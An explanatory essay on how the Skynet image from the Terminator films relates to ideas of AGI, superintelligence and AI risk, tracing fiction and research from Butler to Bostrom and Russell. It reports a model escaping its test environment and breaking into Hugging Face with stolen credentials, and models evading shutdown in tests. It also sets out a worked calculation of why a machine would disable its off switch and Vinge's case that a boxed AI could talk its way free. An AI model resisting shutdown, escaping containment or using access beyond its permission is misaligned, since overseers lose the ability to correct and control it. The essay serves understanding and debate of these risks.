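# The Skynet image of artificial general intelligence and its effect on the AI field

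## What Skynet is, and what is meant by AGI and uploading

Skynet is the fictional military computer in the *Terminator* films, which the director James Cameron began in 1984. In the story, the United States puts Skynet in charge of its defences, and Skynet starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors. For followers of popular culture, the name has long been synonymous with artificial intelligence (AI) that turns on its makers, according to *The Terminator*, Reason's review of the first film. The review also records a complaint by Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, that every article about the company in its early days ran the same Terminator photo.

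The comparison is still current. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, report that "Skynet Day" has become shorthand for 22 July 2026. The phrase refers to an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. (The US National Security Agency also had a real programme called Skynet, which used phone metadata to track suspected terrorists. As NDTV's *The Skynet Question* makes clear, it had little in common with the film's computer beyond the name.)

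Many AI researchers resent the comparison with Skynet. They say it exaggerates the danger of extinction and draws attention away from unemployment, disinformation and autonomous weapons, as the BBC's *How 1984's The Terminator predicted our AI fears* reported in 2024. Whether the image is accurate is a separate question from whether it has had any effect, such as changing what the public fears or what researchers choose to study. People often assume the answer to the second question.

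### The plot in 1984 and in 1991

In the first film, almost everything we learn about Skynet comes from one conversation in a stolen car. Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, explains to Sarah Connor, a young woman in Los Angeles, why a machine is trying to kill her. A draft of the screenplay on the website Movie script stuff has the full speech. Reese says there was a nuclear war, and the survivors did not know that the machines had started it. A new and powerful defence computer, "hooked into everything" and trusted to run it all, "got smart". It then saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them.

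Automated factories then built patrol machines called Hunter-Killers, and most of the survivors ended up in camps "for orderly disposal". The machines kept some people alive to load bodies, including Reese, who has a number burned into his forearm. In a later scene, Reese names the computer and says that a private contractor built it for SAC-NORAD, the American nuclear bomber and missile command and its air-defence counterpart. By 2029, a human resistance led by John Connor, Sarah's future son, has smashed Skynet's defences. As a last move, Skynet sends a Terminator, an armoured robot covered in living tissue, back to 1984 to kill Sarah before she conceives him. Despite its later fame, Skynet is a small part of the film, and the characters say its name twice by the BBC's count.

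In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a reprogrammed Terminator that has come to protect the young John Connor explains more of the history. Miles Dyson, an engineer at Cyberdyne Systems, develops a revolutionary processor from the remains of the first Terminator. Cyberdyne becomes the largest supplier of military computers, its systems fly stealth bombers without crews, and Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet. The system goes online on 4 August 1997, and humans no longer make strategic defence decisions. Skynet learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet fires nuclear missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counter-attack will destroy its enemies at home, and three billion people die.

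A quantity that grows at a geometric rate is multiplied by the same factor in every equal interval. The film doesn't give the factor, but if Skynet's abilities had doubled every day, they would have multiplied by 2<sup>25</sup>, or more than 33 million, in the twenty-five days between the two dates.

Most of what people now remember as the Skynet story comes from the second film. In the first film, Reese doesn't mention Skynet becoming self-aware or anyone trying to shut it down, and in his account nobody provokes it. Later retellings combine the two versions. EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)*, a reference entry on the 1984 film, describes Skynet as developing self-awareness, though Reese says only that it got smart. Reese is also repeating what others told him ("they say"), since he was born after the war.

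Skynet's motive also differs between the two films. According to the BBC article, the Skynet of 1984 overinterprets its programming when it classes all of humanity as a threat, while the Skynet of 1991 acts out of self-interest. The article is plainly right about the 1991 film, but its account of the 1984 film goes a little beyond the dialogue, because Reese never says what Skynet's instructions were. A computer that sees everyone as a threat might be protecting the country or itself, and whether either motive is malicious is a separate question.

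In the 2003 film, Skynet is software spread across thousands of servers, with no core to attack. In the 2019 film, a different AI, Legion, takes its place. Cameron has called the sequels between his 1991 film and the 2019 one "discountable", and commentators usually retell the 1991 version.

EBSCO's entry connects the story with the spread of computers in the 1980s and with the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Others had imagined a computer in charge of a nuclear arsenal before Cameron, but he added a killer robot, and picture editors still use images of the robot.

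### Artificial general intelligence, a term younger than the film

Nobody in either film calls Skynet an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the term was probably not in use in 1984. Its earliest known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland prepared for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud was writing about war, and he used the term for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace people in nearly any industrial or military operation.

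Unlike Cameron, Gubrud feared conflict between states whose machines do what their owners want. He argued that if machines could run military production by themselves, a country could quickly multiply its arsenal. Two roughly equal rivals would then each feel pressure to start building first. Once both were heavily armed, the side that struck first would have an advantage, and warning times would shrink. Gubrud had little patience with fictional superweapons, and remarked that serious combat does not leave "much room for fancy swordplay or gothic revenge scenarios".

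The term did not catch on immediately. In the early 2000s, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a book about machines with broad abilities, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". They seem not to have known of Gubrud's paper. The book came out in 2007, and the term stayed in use. People who call Skynet an AGI are therefore using a term that came after the story.

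AGI means a machine that can do most intellectual tasks a person can. A chess program is narrow AI because it can only play chess. A single system that could draft a contract, work out why a car will not start and learn a new card game from the rulebook would be a candidate for AGI. Skynet fits the label well enough, since it runs factories, plans campaigns and invents weapons. Real weapons do not need general intelligence. Thorne, in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, describes Ukrainian drones that can lock onto a target and finish an attack after jamming has cut the link to the operator. These drones need sensors, recognition software, navigation and a weapon.

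Bergmann and Downie (2024), in the IBM explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, define AGI as matching or exceeding human abilities "across any task", but add that researchers have no consensus on what would qualify. A system that outdoes professionals at law and programming but fails a puzzle an average child can solve would not meet this definition, though it would meet one that required only "most" tasks.

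### Superintelligence, the singularity and loss of control

Superintelligence means a mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, such as a system that proved theorems no mathematician could and also out-negotiated every diplomat. AGI can be much less capable. A machine about as capable as a competent office worker would count as AGI, but it could not defeat an army. Writers on security sometimes treat the two as the same thing, as *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, does in its opening definition. The distinction matters little in the films because Skynet seems to pass from ordinary computer to superior mind almost at once.

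An intelligence explosion is one way of getting from AGI to superintelligence. Machines design better machines, which design better ones still. For example, an AI system might find a cheaper way to train AI systems, and a system trained that way might find an even cheaper one. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. In a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*, he called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. Skynet's geometric learning in the 1991 account resembles an intelligence explosion but is not quite one, because Skynet learns quickly without designing a successor.

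The approach to that point may also be much less dramatic than Skynet's single night in August. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, expected gradual, messy improvements that blur the line between narrow AI and AGI. Fast, recursive improvement would come only after machines began to cross that line.

"Singularity" is the least precise of these terms. It usually means a predicted turning point after which superhuman intelligence makes the future hard to foresee. For example, a government can plan schools twenty years ahead because it has some idea what work people will be doing, but after a singularity it would have no such idea. Reason's review defines the word as the point where technology moves beyond human control, which makes it sound disastrous by definition. Loss of control is the danger the films dramatise, but people could still control technology in a future they cannot predict.

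Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The system need not be conscious, hostile or especially clever. For example, if a model copied itself onto rented servers in several countries, its developers could switch off the original but the copies would keep running. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) treats such a system as a new class of threat to the state, and says that defence planners overlook it because they assume the adversary is human.

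In the break-in at Hugging Face, the model acted outside the limits its developers had set, which is one part of loss of control. An escape becomes loss of control in the full sense only if people cannot then shut the system down. In May 2025, Palisade Research tested whether OpenAI models would allow themselves to be switched off when instructed to. NDTV reports that o3 evaded shutdown in 7 of 100 runs and Codex-mini in 12. These were controlled tests, and the researchers could stop the models throughout.

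### Mind uploading

Mind uploading, which researchers also call whole brain emulation, is the idea of making software that thinks as a particular person did. It would require scanning that person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and the connections between them, then building and running a working model of that structure in software. If someone uploaded a retired schoolteacher, the program should remember her pupils' names, laugh at the same jokes and vote as she would have. No one has done this with a human brain.

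An upload could do most of the intellectual tasks that its original could, so it would be an AGI by the definition above. Engineers have to give a designed machine its goals, or train it until it acquires some, and they may get them wrong. An upload would instead inherit the loves, scruples and grudges of a human being, which is why some writers have seen uploading as a safer way to build thinking machines. This would not guarantee safety, since human beings have done great harm to each other.

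### What would count as evidence of influence

The Skynet image could have affected the world through public opinion, weapons policy, the choices of AI researchers, and the text AI models learn from. In each case, it is easy to show that people mention the films but much harder to show that the films had any effect.

Reason's reviewer says that images of murderous metal machines make the public more frightened of AI than it should be. That may be right, but to test it, researchers would need to compare people who have seen such films with similar people who have not, and to rule out the possibility that people already uneasy about machines are more likely to watch them. An experiment that assigns viewers to films at random avoids that problem, though it measures the effect of one evening's viewing rather than forty years of exposure.

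To show that the Skynet image affected weapons policy, the evidence would have to be a rule or purchase that officials changed with the image in mind, preferably documented in minutes or testimony. A mention of Skynet alone can be weak evidence. In 2019 the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an AI system with predetermined responses that would detect a nuclear attack and direct the reply. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) likened it to the Soviet Union's semi-automatic "Dead Hand". Lowther and McGiffin made the proposal even though they expected it to be compared to Skynet and said so, in a passage quoted in Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. Opponents of automation also use the name. Arms Control Association's *'Skynet' Revisited* grants that none of the Pentagon's plans look quite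 like Skynet, but it objects to building blocks that gradually reduce the human role in nuclear decisions.

The effect on researchers is harder to judge, because the image might have drawn some to the subject of AI risk and made others ashamed to be associated with it. The BBC article has anecdotes of both favourable and unfavourable reactions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks (the brain-inspired method behind most current AI), enjoyed the film in 1984 and was pleased that it showed the technology as promising. The AI researcher Michael Wooldridge built a book chapter around a complaint about "the Terminator narrative". The films have also reached the classroom. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) offers Skynet as a case study for students. Showing an effect on research, though, would require records of what people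 decided to work on or avoid, with the reasons they gave at the time.

The last route did not exist in 1984. Developers first train a language model to predict a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining. That text includes many stories and arguments about AI that turns on people, and a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tests models on first-person decisions drawn from science fiction scenes, including Skynet's decision to build Terminators. But a model's answer doesn't show whether the stories caused it. To find out, researchers would have to train two models on the same text, but with the stories of hostile machines removed for one, and compare how the models behave.

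## Hostile machines in fiction and in early AI research, 1872 to 1993

The fear that machines might take over from people was more than a century old when *The Terminator* opened in 1984. Novelists wrote about it first. Mathematicians took it up in the 1950s, and two of the most prominent cited a Victorian novelist. By the mid-1960s, film-makers were asking computer scientists for advice. Fiction and research clearly influenced each other, although the only evidence for some of the most likely-looking borrowings is the dates.

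### Butler, Čapek and Asimov

Samuel Butler was an English sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read Darwin and began to wonder whether machines were evolving too. In *Darwin among the Machines*, an 1863 newspaper article, he argued that people were steadily giving machines more power to regulate themselves. He predicted that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race" and recommended destroying every machine. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, quotes this prediction.

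Butler reused the argument in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The people of the imaginary country Erewhon have destroyed their advanced machinery after reading a treatise, and they confiscate the narrator's watch. In the treatise, people keep improving machines because whoever has the better machine does better, until a human being is little more than an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid". The machines have no plan and never attack anyone. Butler was writing satire, and it is hard to tell how much of this he believed.

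Machines turned violent in *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech playwright Karel Čapek. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Čapek's robots are workers made in a factory from artificial flesh. After one of the factory's scientists makes some of them more like human beings, they turn on people for the reasons slaves might, wanting to stop serving and to rule. They kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. In the process they lose the formula for making more robots.

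Isaac Asimov, who started publishing robot stories in 1940, was tired of this plot. He called the fear that a creation will turn on its creator the "Frankenstein complex", and wrote about robots as engineered products with safeguards. His Three Laws of Robotics require a robot

1. not to injure a human being, or allow one to come to harm by doing nothing;
2. to obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law;
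3. to protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with either of the other laws.

Much of the fun of the stories is in seeing the safeguards go wrong. In *Runaround* (1942), an engineer on Mercury casually orders a robot to fetch some selenium from a dangerous pool. The order is weak, and the designers have strengthened the robot's Third Law because the robot was so expensive. At a certain distance from the pool, the order and the Third Law balance, so the robot runs in circles while the men who need the selenium are in danger.

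Jack Williamson went further in *With Folded Hands* (1947). His robots follow exactly the directive their maker gave them, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They therefore forbid anything that might cause an injury, and they operate on the brains of people who object.

### Turing and Wiener

Alan Turing, who had laid the theoretical foundations of computing in the 1930s, repeated Butler's prediction on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme. In his talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, citing *Erewhon*.

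Turing didn't say that the machines would want control, and part of the talk was a tease aimed at intellectuals who might fear for their jobs. But he returned to the subject elsewhere that year. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his remark that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and that even then our species should feel greatly humbled.

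Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the danger a mechanism. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with a common reason for dismissing Butler, which was that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. His counterexample was a program that played checkers. A simple version gives each possible move a score:

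score = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (mobility) + …

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on set how much each feature matters, and the program picks the move with the highest score. A learning version also reviews its past games and adjusts the weights to best fit the games it won. After ten to twenty hours of play, the program could beat its programmer with a strategy that nobody had programmed.

Wiener accepted that people could probably understand any machine they built, given time, but he thought a fast machine might finish its task before they understood it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator may have an off switch but not know until too late that he needs to use it.

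Wiener then turned to stories about wishes. In *The Monkey's Paw*, by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then arrives, reports that the machinery has killed the young man, and hands over £200 in consolation. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a boy orders a broom to carry water and doesn't know how to stop it. Wiener's industrial version was a bottle factory programmed to maximise production, which bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouses with bottles nobody will buy. He concluded that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

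Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation of Norbert Wiener's article in *Science* a few months after it appeared there. Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that whatever it does follows from its program and its data. He was right about the will. But machinery without a will can still bankrupt the owner of Wiener's bottle factory by making more bottles than he can sell, and a program can follow its instructions exactly and still surprise the person who wrote them.

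### Good, Minsky and HAL

I. J. Good was Turing's statistician at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, where the two men used to talk about intelligent machines. By 1959 he was predicting an "explosion" once machines could design better machines. He thought the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

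In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine at the level of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and one at the level of the baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could educate the Newton-level machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

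Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965) contains the best-known version of the argument. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the conclusion depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. If every redesign makes the machine 10 per cent more capable, fifty redesigns make it more than a hundred times as capable. But if the first redesign adds 10 per cent and each later one adds half the percentage of the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Good had considered the possibility of a ceiling in 1962 and thought it "odds on" that there was none.

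Good favored building the machine. His 1966 paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He later grew more worried, and in 1970 he pointed out that switching off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and then replace them with robots. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good, then in his eighties, suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". Good blamed international competition.

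Stanley Kubrick was preparing *2001: A Space Odyssey* while Good was publishing this work. In a memo dated 22 September 1965, reproduced in BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’*, Kubrick asked a colleague to find him "a mad computer expert" to advise on dialogue and jargon. He consulted Good about supercomputers because of Good's writing on the subject, and also consulted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT.

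Minsky described his part in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in recorded interviews in 2011. In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, he says that Kubrick first came to ask about computer graphics but in the end had artists draw the computer displays by hand. At the studio, Kubrick asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky told him that they would have very good voices but probably wouldn't understand much of what they were saying. The visit took about three days. In *I created part of 2001*, Minsky remembers sketching the mechanical hands of the film's space pod, probably on the back of an envelope.

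Marvin Minsky is very unlikely to have suggested that HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, should kill anyone. In *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, he recalls that Kubrick wouldn't tell him the plot, so he knew little about HAL except that the film would have an intelligent machine in it. Still, the computer scientist David Stork wrote that only Kubrick and his co-writer, Arthur C. Clarke, had more influence than Minsky on the film's vision of computing, and *Discover* counts HAL among those Minsky influenced.

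In the film 2001: A Space Odyssey, HAL wrongly reports that a part is about to fail. The two astronauts who are awake decide to disconnect HAL, but it reads their lips and kills everyone on board except one man, who shuts it down. HAL wants to complete the mission and believes the crew are putting it at risk. Clarke's novel adds that HAL made the original error because it could not reconcile its duty to report accurately with mission control's order to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew. HAL doesn't hate humanity, and there is no intelligence explosion, since HAL doesn't design anything.

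Clarke knew the research. In his novel, engineers are able to build HAL because Minsky and Good have discovered how to grow artificial neural networks. In *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968), Clarke quoted both men and repeated Good's warning that building an ultraintelligent machine would be "playing with fire", but he expected people and machines to coexist for centuries with few conflicts. The researchers gave Clarke and Kubrick a plausible account of how a thinking machine might come about and how it would talk, but the murders seem to have been the film-makers' own idea.

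### Computers in charge of nuclear weapons

Good's 1962 essay also describes a scenario that resembles the plot of a later film. If America and Russia each built an ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, the two machines might hold a summit conference by satellite and decide to connect themselves into one. Good thought this could lead to world government, and guessed that it might all happen by 1978.

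Four years later the British novelist D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, which became the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* in 1970. The United States gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles so that no human panic can start a war. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and the two demand a link. When the governments cut it, the machines fire missiles until they restore it. Colossus then takes control of the world and offers people a choice between peace under its rule and death. Its builders told it to prevent war, and it is still trying to do so. The likeness to Good's summit is striking, but nothing shows that Jones had read him. (Good had also worked with a real computer called Colossus at Bletchley Park, but Britain kept that machine secret until the 1970s, so the name is probably a coincidence.)

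In Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967), American, Soviet and Chinese war computers merge into a single mind called AM. AM hates people because they gave it the ability to think but no use for it. It kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. AM is closer to the popular idea of Skynet than HAL or Colossus is. After Ellison complained that *The Terminator* plagiarized his work, the distributor added an acknowledgement of his works to the film, but his complaint was mainly about a television episode on soldiers from the future.

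By 1984, the idea of a computer in command of nuclear weapons exaggerated what already existed. The United States had used computers to direct its air defences since the late 1950s. A Soviet missile would take about half an hour to reach America, or perhaps ten minutes if launched from a submarine near the coast, so a president might have only a few minutes to decide whether a warning was real. In November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, falsely showed a massive Soviet attack because a training exercise had got into the live system. A faulty chip caused more false alarms in June 1980. Officers checked the radar and satellite data each time and found no missiles.

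A viewer might have concluded from those incidents either that computers were too unreliable to trust with nuclear weapons or that people were too slow to be left in charge of them. In 1983 the Pentagon announced a programme to develop military AI, including a self-driving vehicle and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The Soviet "Dead Hand" went into service only in 1985, and the Western public did not hear of it until the 1990s, so Cameron could not have been thinking of it.

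In *WarGames* (1983), 22 per cent of American missile crews fail to launch when ordered during a surprise drill, so officials replace them with a computer that has spent years simulating nuclear wars. A teenager breaks into it by telephone, thinking it belongs to a games company, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer is not hostile to people, but it tries to win without distinguishing the game from reality, and begins searching for the real launch codes. It then plays noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that neither side can win, finds that the same is true of nuclear war, and stops.

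Wiener had described this danger twenty-three years earlier. He pointed out that nobody could train a learning machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. Programmers would have to use war games instead. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, Wiener warned, the machine might choose a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed national survival.

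The film also had an effect in Washington, which the journalist Fred Kaplan describes in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war. President Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983. At a White House meeting the following Wednesday, he described the plot to his advisers and a group of congressmen, and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the military's most sensitive computers. Vessey told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. A review followed, and in September 1984, less than six weeks before *The Terminator* opened, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers.

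The screenwriters had taken the idea of the break-in partly from Willis Ware, a computer security specialist at the RAND Corporation who had been warning about such intrusions since the 1960s. According to Kaplan, they asked him whether their plot was plausible, and he said it was. Ware's warning thus reached the president through a film, after years in which officials had done little with it. A House committee report on the computer crime bill of 1984 also cited *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how someone could use a home computer to dial into other machines.

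The sequence of a question, an answer and then a directive is unusually good evidence that a film affected policy. The directive might still have been issued without the film, because specialists were already pressing for better security. Reagan was worried about a human intruder, and the policy protected computers from people without addressing the risk that a computer might start a war by itself.

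### Vinge, and whether films invented the fear

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote prize-winning science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a symposium sponsored by NASA that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He took the idea of a runaway process from Good but thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence, which was that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

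Vinge argued against the two obvious safeguards. The first is to lock the machine up and let it communicate only with its keepers. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being a prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of their time. Over some years, he argued, the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would lead to freedom. The second safeguard is to build in rules such as Asimov's. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would prefer the dangerous kind. For the same reason, he doubted that governments could stop the research, even if they all feared it.

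Vinge thought science-fiction writers were probably the first to feel the effect of these ideas. When they tried to write realistic stories about the future, they kept running into "an opaque wall" because they could not say what minds greater than their own would do. The essay's bibliography lists the novels *Dune* and *Blood Music* alongside papers on neurons and computer hardware. The essay came out two years after the second *Terminator* film, but his idea predated the film. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge lists a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first printed piece on the singularity.

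The fear of machines taking over therefore did not begin with films. Turing predicted a takeover on the radio seventeen years before HAL and thirty-three years before Skynet, and Wiener and Good had both published their main arguments before *2001* came out. It is more accurate to say that fiction as a whole came first, since Butler wrote eighty-eight years before Turing's talk, and both Turing and Wiener named him.

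Some ideas that AI researchers later set out formally appeared earlier in fiction. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program that spreads from computer to computer learns to protect itself and gather resources, then fakes its own death to grow in secret. lukeprog listed the book in 2012 as an early source for such ideas. But he made the list knowing which ideas had become important, and a story can come before a theory without influencing it.

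Dates are also little evidence of how many people were afraid. Far more people saw *2001* and *The Terminator* than read Wiener or Good, so films could have spread a fear they did not invent. In the 1960s Good already felt he was competing with fiction for the subject. He wrote that his remarks about machines that people would fear, respect and perhaps even love were "worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction".

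## How the Skynet plot compares with researchers' arguments about AI risk

Most researchers who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI are worried about indifference rather than hatred. They fear that a capable machine would pursue a goal that gives human welfare no weight, and would harm people the way a farmer ploughing a field kills the mice in it, without ill will.

Wiener's bottle factory, which ruins its owner by making too many bottles, was already an example of a machine that does harm through indifference. But unlike Skynet, the factory would not have resisted being switched off. "The Basic AI Drives", a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, gives a general argument for why even a machine with a harmless goal might resist.

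### The chess robot

A robot that plays chess sounds safe, but Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that it could be dangerous unless its designers took great care. Steve Omohundro, who worked at Self-Aware Systems in California, went through the reasoning in a ten-minute talk that March, and later published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). It has three steps:

1. The robot takes whichever actions it predicts will lead to the most good chess.
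2. It predicts that it will play no chess after someone unplugs it.
3. It therefore ranks being unplugged very low, and acts to prevent it.

A chess-playing robot could try to stop people from unplugging it even if nobody had programmed it to want to survive. It would need only a goal, some ability to predict the results of its actions, and some means of preventing the unplugging. For the same reason, it would have grounds to acquire more computing power, copy itself, improve its own program, and resist anyone who tried to change its goal. Omohundro said it would "behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

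Omohundro called these tendencies drives and claimed they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) mentions an exception, a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, which would have no reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. But he thought such goals were irrelevant to most real systems.

Omohundro also explained why he expected advanced machines to pursue their goals so consistently. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She will pay for each journey to a city she prefers and end up where she started, with less money. According to a theorem in economics, an agent avoids such traps only if it behaves as though it were maximising expected utility, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Omohundro thought a machine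 that could rewrite itself would remove any flaw that exposed it to such losses.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, was more cautious on this point. He observed that an agent that never expects to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit its inconsistent beliefs loses little by having them, and saves the effort of correcting them.

### Bostrom's two theses

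Bostrom divided the case into two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might have no aim except to count the grains of sand on a beach, and Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine with that goal than one with humanlike values. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some subgoals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He discussed five such subgoals, most of which have some parallel in the *Terminator* films.

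| Subgoal | Why it helps with most goals | Nearest parallel in the films |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can go on working towards its goal | Skynet fights back when its operators try to shut it down |
| Keeping the same final goal | A future self with another goal would abandon the present one | None for Skynet, but the resistance reprograms a Terminator to fight for the other side |
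| Becoming more intelligent | The agent makes better decisions | Skynet learns at a geometric rate |
| Improving technology | The agent gets more out of the same materials | Skynet develops new weapons and a time machine |
| Acquiring resources | Matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any purpose | Hardly any, since Skynet attacks people as a threat and not for their resources |

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, and nobody calls that a drive. He also thought that software might place little value on any particular computer, because it could copy itself to another and would only need some copy to go on pursuing the goal. Omohundro similarly argued in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) that a machine would store its information in several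 places because damage is usually local. The 2003 film coincidentally fits this argument, since its Skynet has no core to attack.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* restated the instrumental convergence thesis. The philosopher John Danaher, who summarised it for IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, noted that shared subgoals would make a superintelligence slightly more predictable but would not reveal its methods. Bostrom expected that a superintelligence could find ways of acquiring resources or protecting itself that no human had thought of.

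### A worked example

Suppose a machine's goal is worth 100 if the machine keeps running and nothing if someone shuts it down. The machine estimates a 50 per cent chance of a shutdown, and it could disable the switch at a cost of 5. Its two options are worth:

- leave the switch alone: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 0) = 50
- disable the switch: 100 − 5 = 95

A machine that maximises expected value will disable the switch. Its calculation includes neither hatred nor fear of death. It also leaves out the operator's welfare, which makes the machine dangerous, because disabling the switch would still be worth 95 even if it injured the operator.

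More generally, let *V* be the value of the goal, *p* the chance of a shutdown and *c* the value lost by disabling the switch. The machine disables the switch if *V* − *c* is greater than (1 − *p*)*V*, which simplifies to *c* < *pV*. Here *pV* is 50, so the machine leaves the switch alone if *c* is more than 50. If *c* is 60, for example, disabling the switch is worth only 40, compared with 50 for leaving it alone. A low chance of shutdown can have the same effect. If *p* is 1 per cent, *pV* is 1, and even a *c* of 5 is too high.

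*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a record of a 2019 online argument, contains a starker version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person who might switch the robot off, and a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person will interfere. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation". He is right within his example, because pressing the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward. When *c* is zero, any risk of shutdown is enough to make pressing it the better choice.

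### The sceptics' reply

Russell was responding to Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Zador and LeCun described HAL and Skynet and argued that an intelligent machine wouldn't want to take over the world. Animals evolved intelligence because it helped them survive, and among primates it also helped them dominate each other. AI systems did not evolve, so their intelligence need not come with an instinct to survive or dominate. Even in nature, intelligence doesn't always come with a drive to dominate. Male elephants fight for dominance, but female Asian elephants live in close groups with no clear hierarchy.

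This argument is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to want power for its own sake, but it doesn't answer the coffee example, because Russell's robot has no instincts. LeCun did answer that example in the debate, essentially by saying that competent engineers would never leave the calculation as Russell wrote it.

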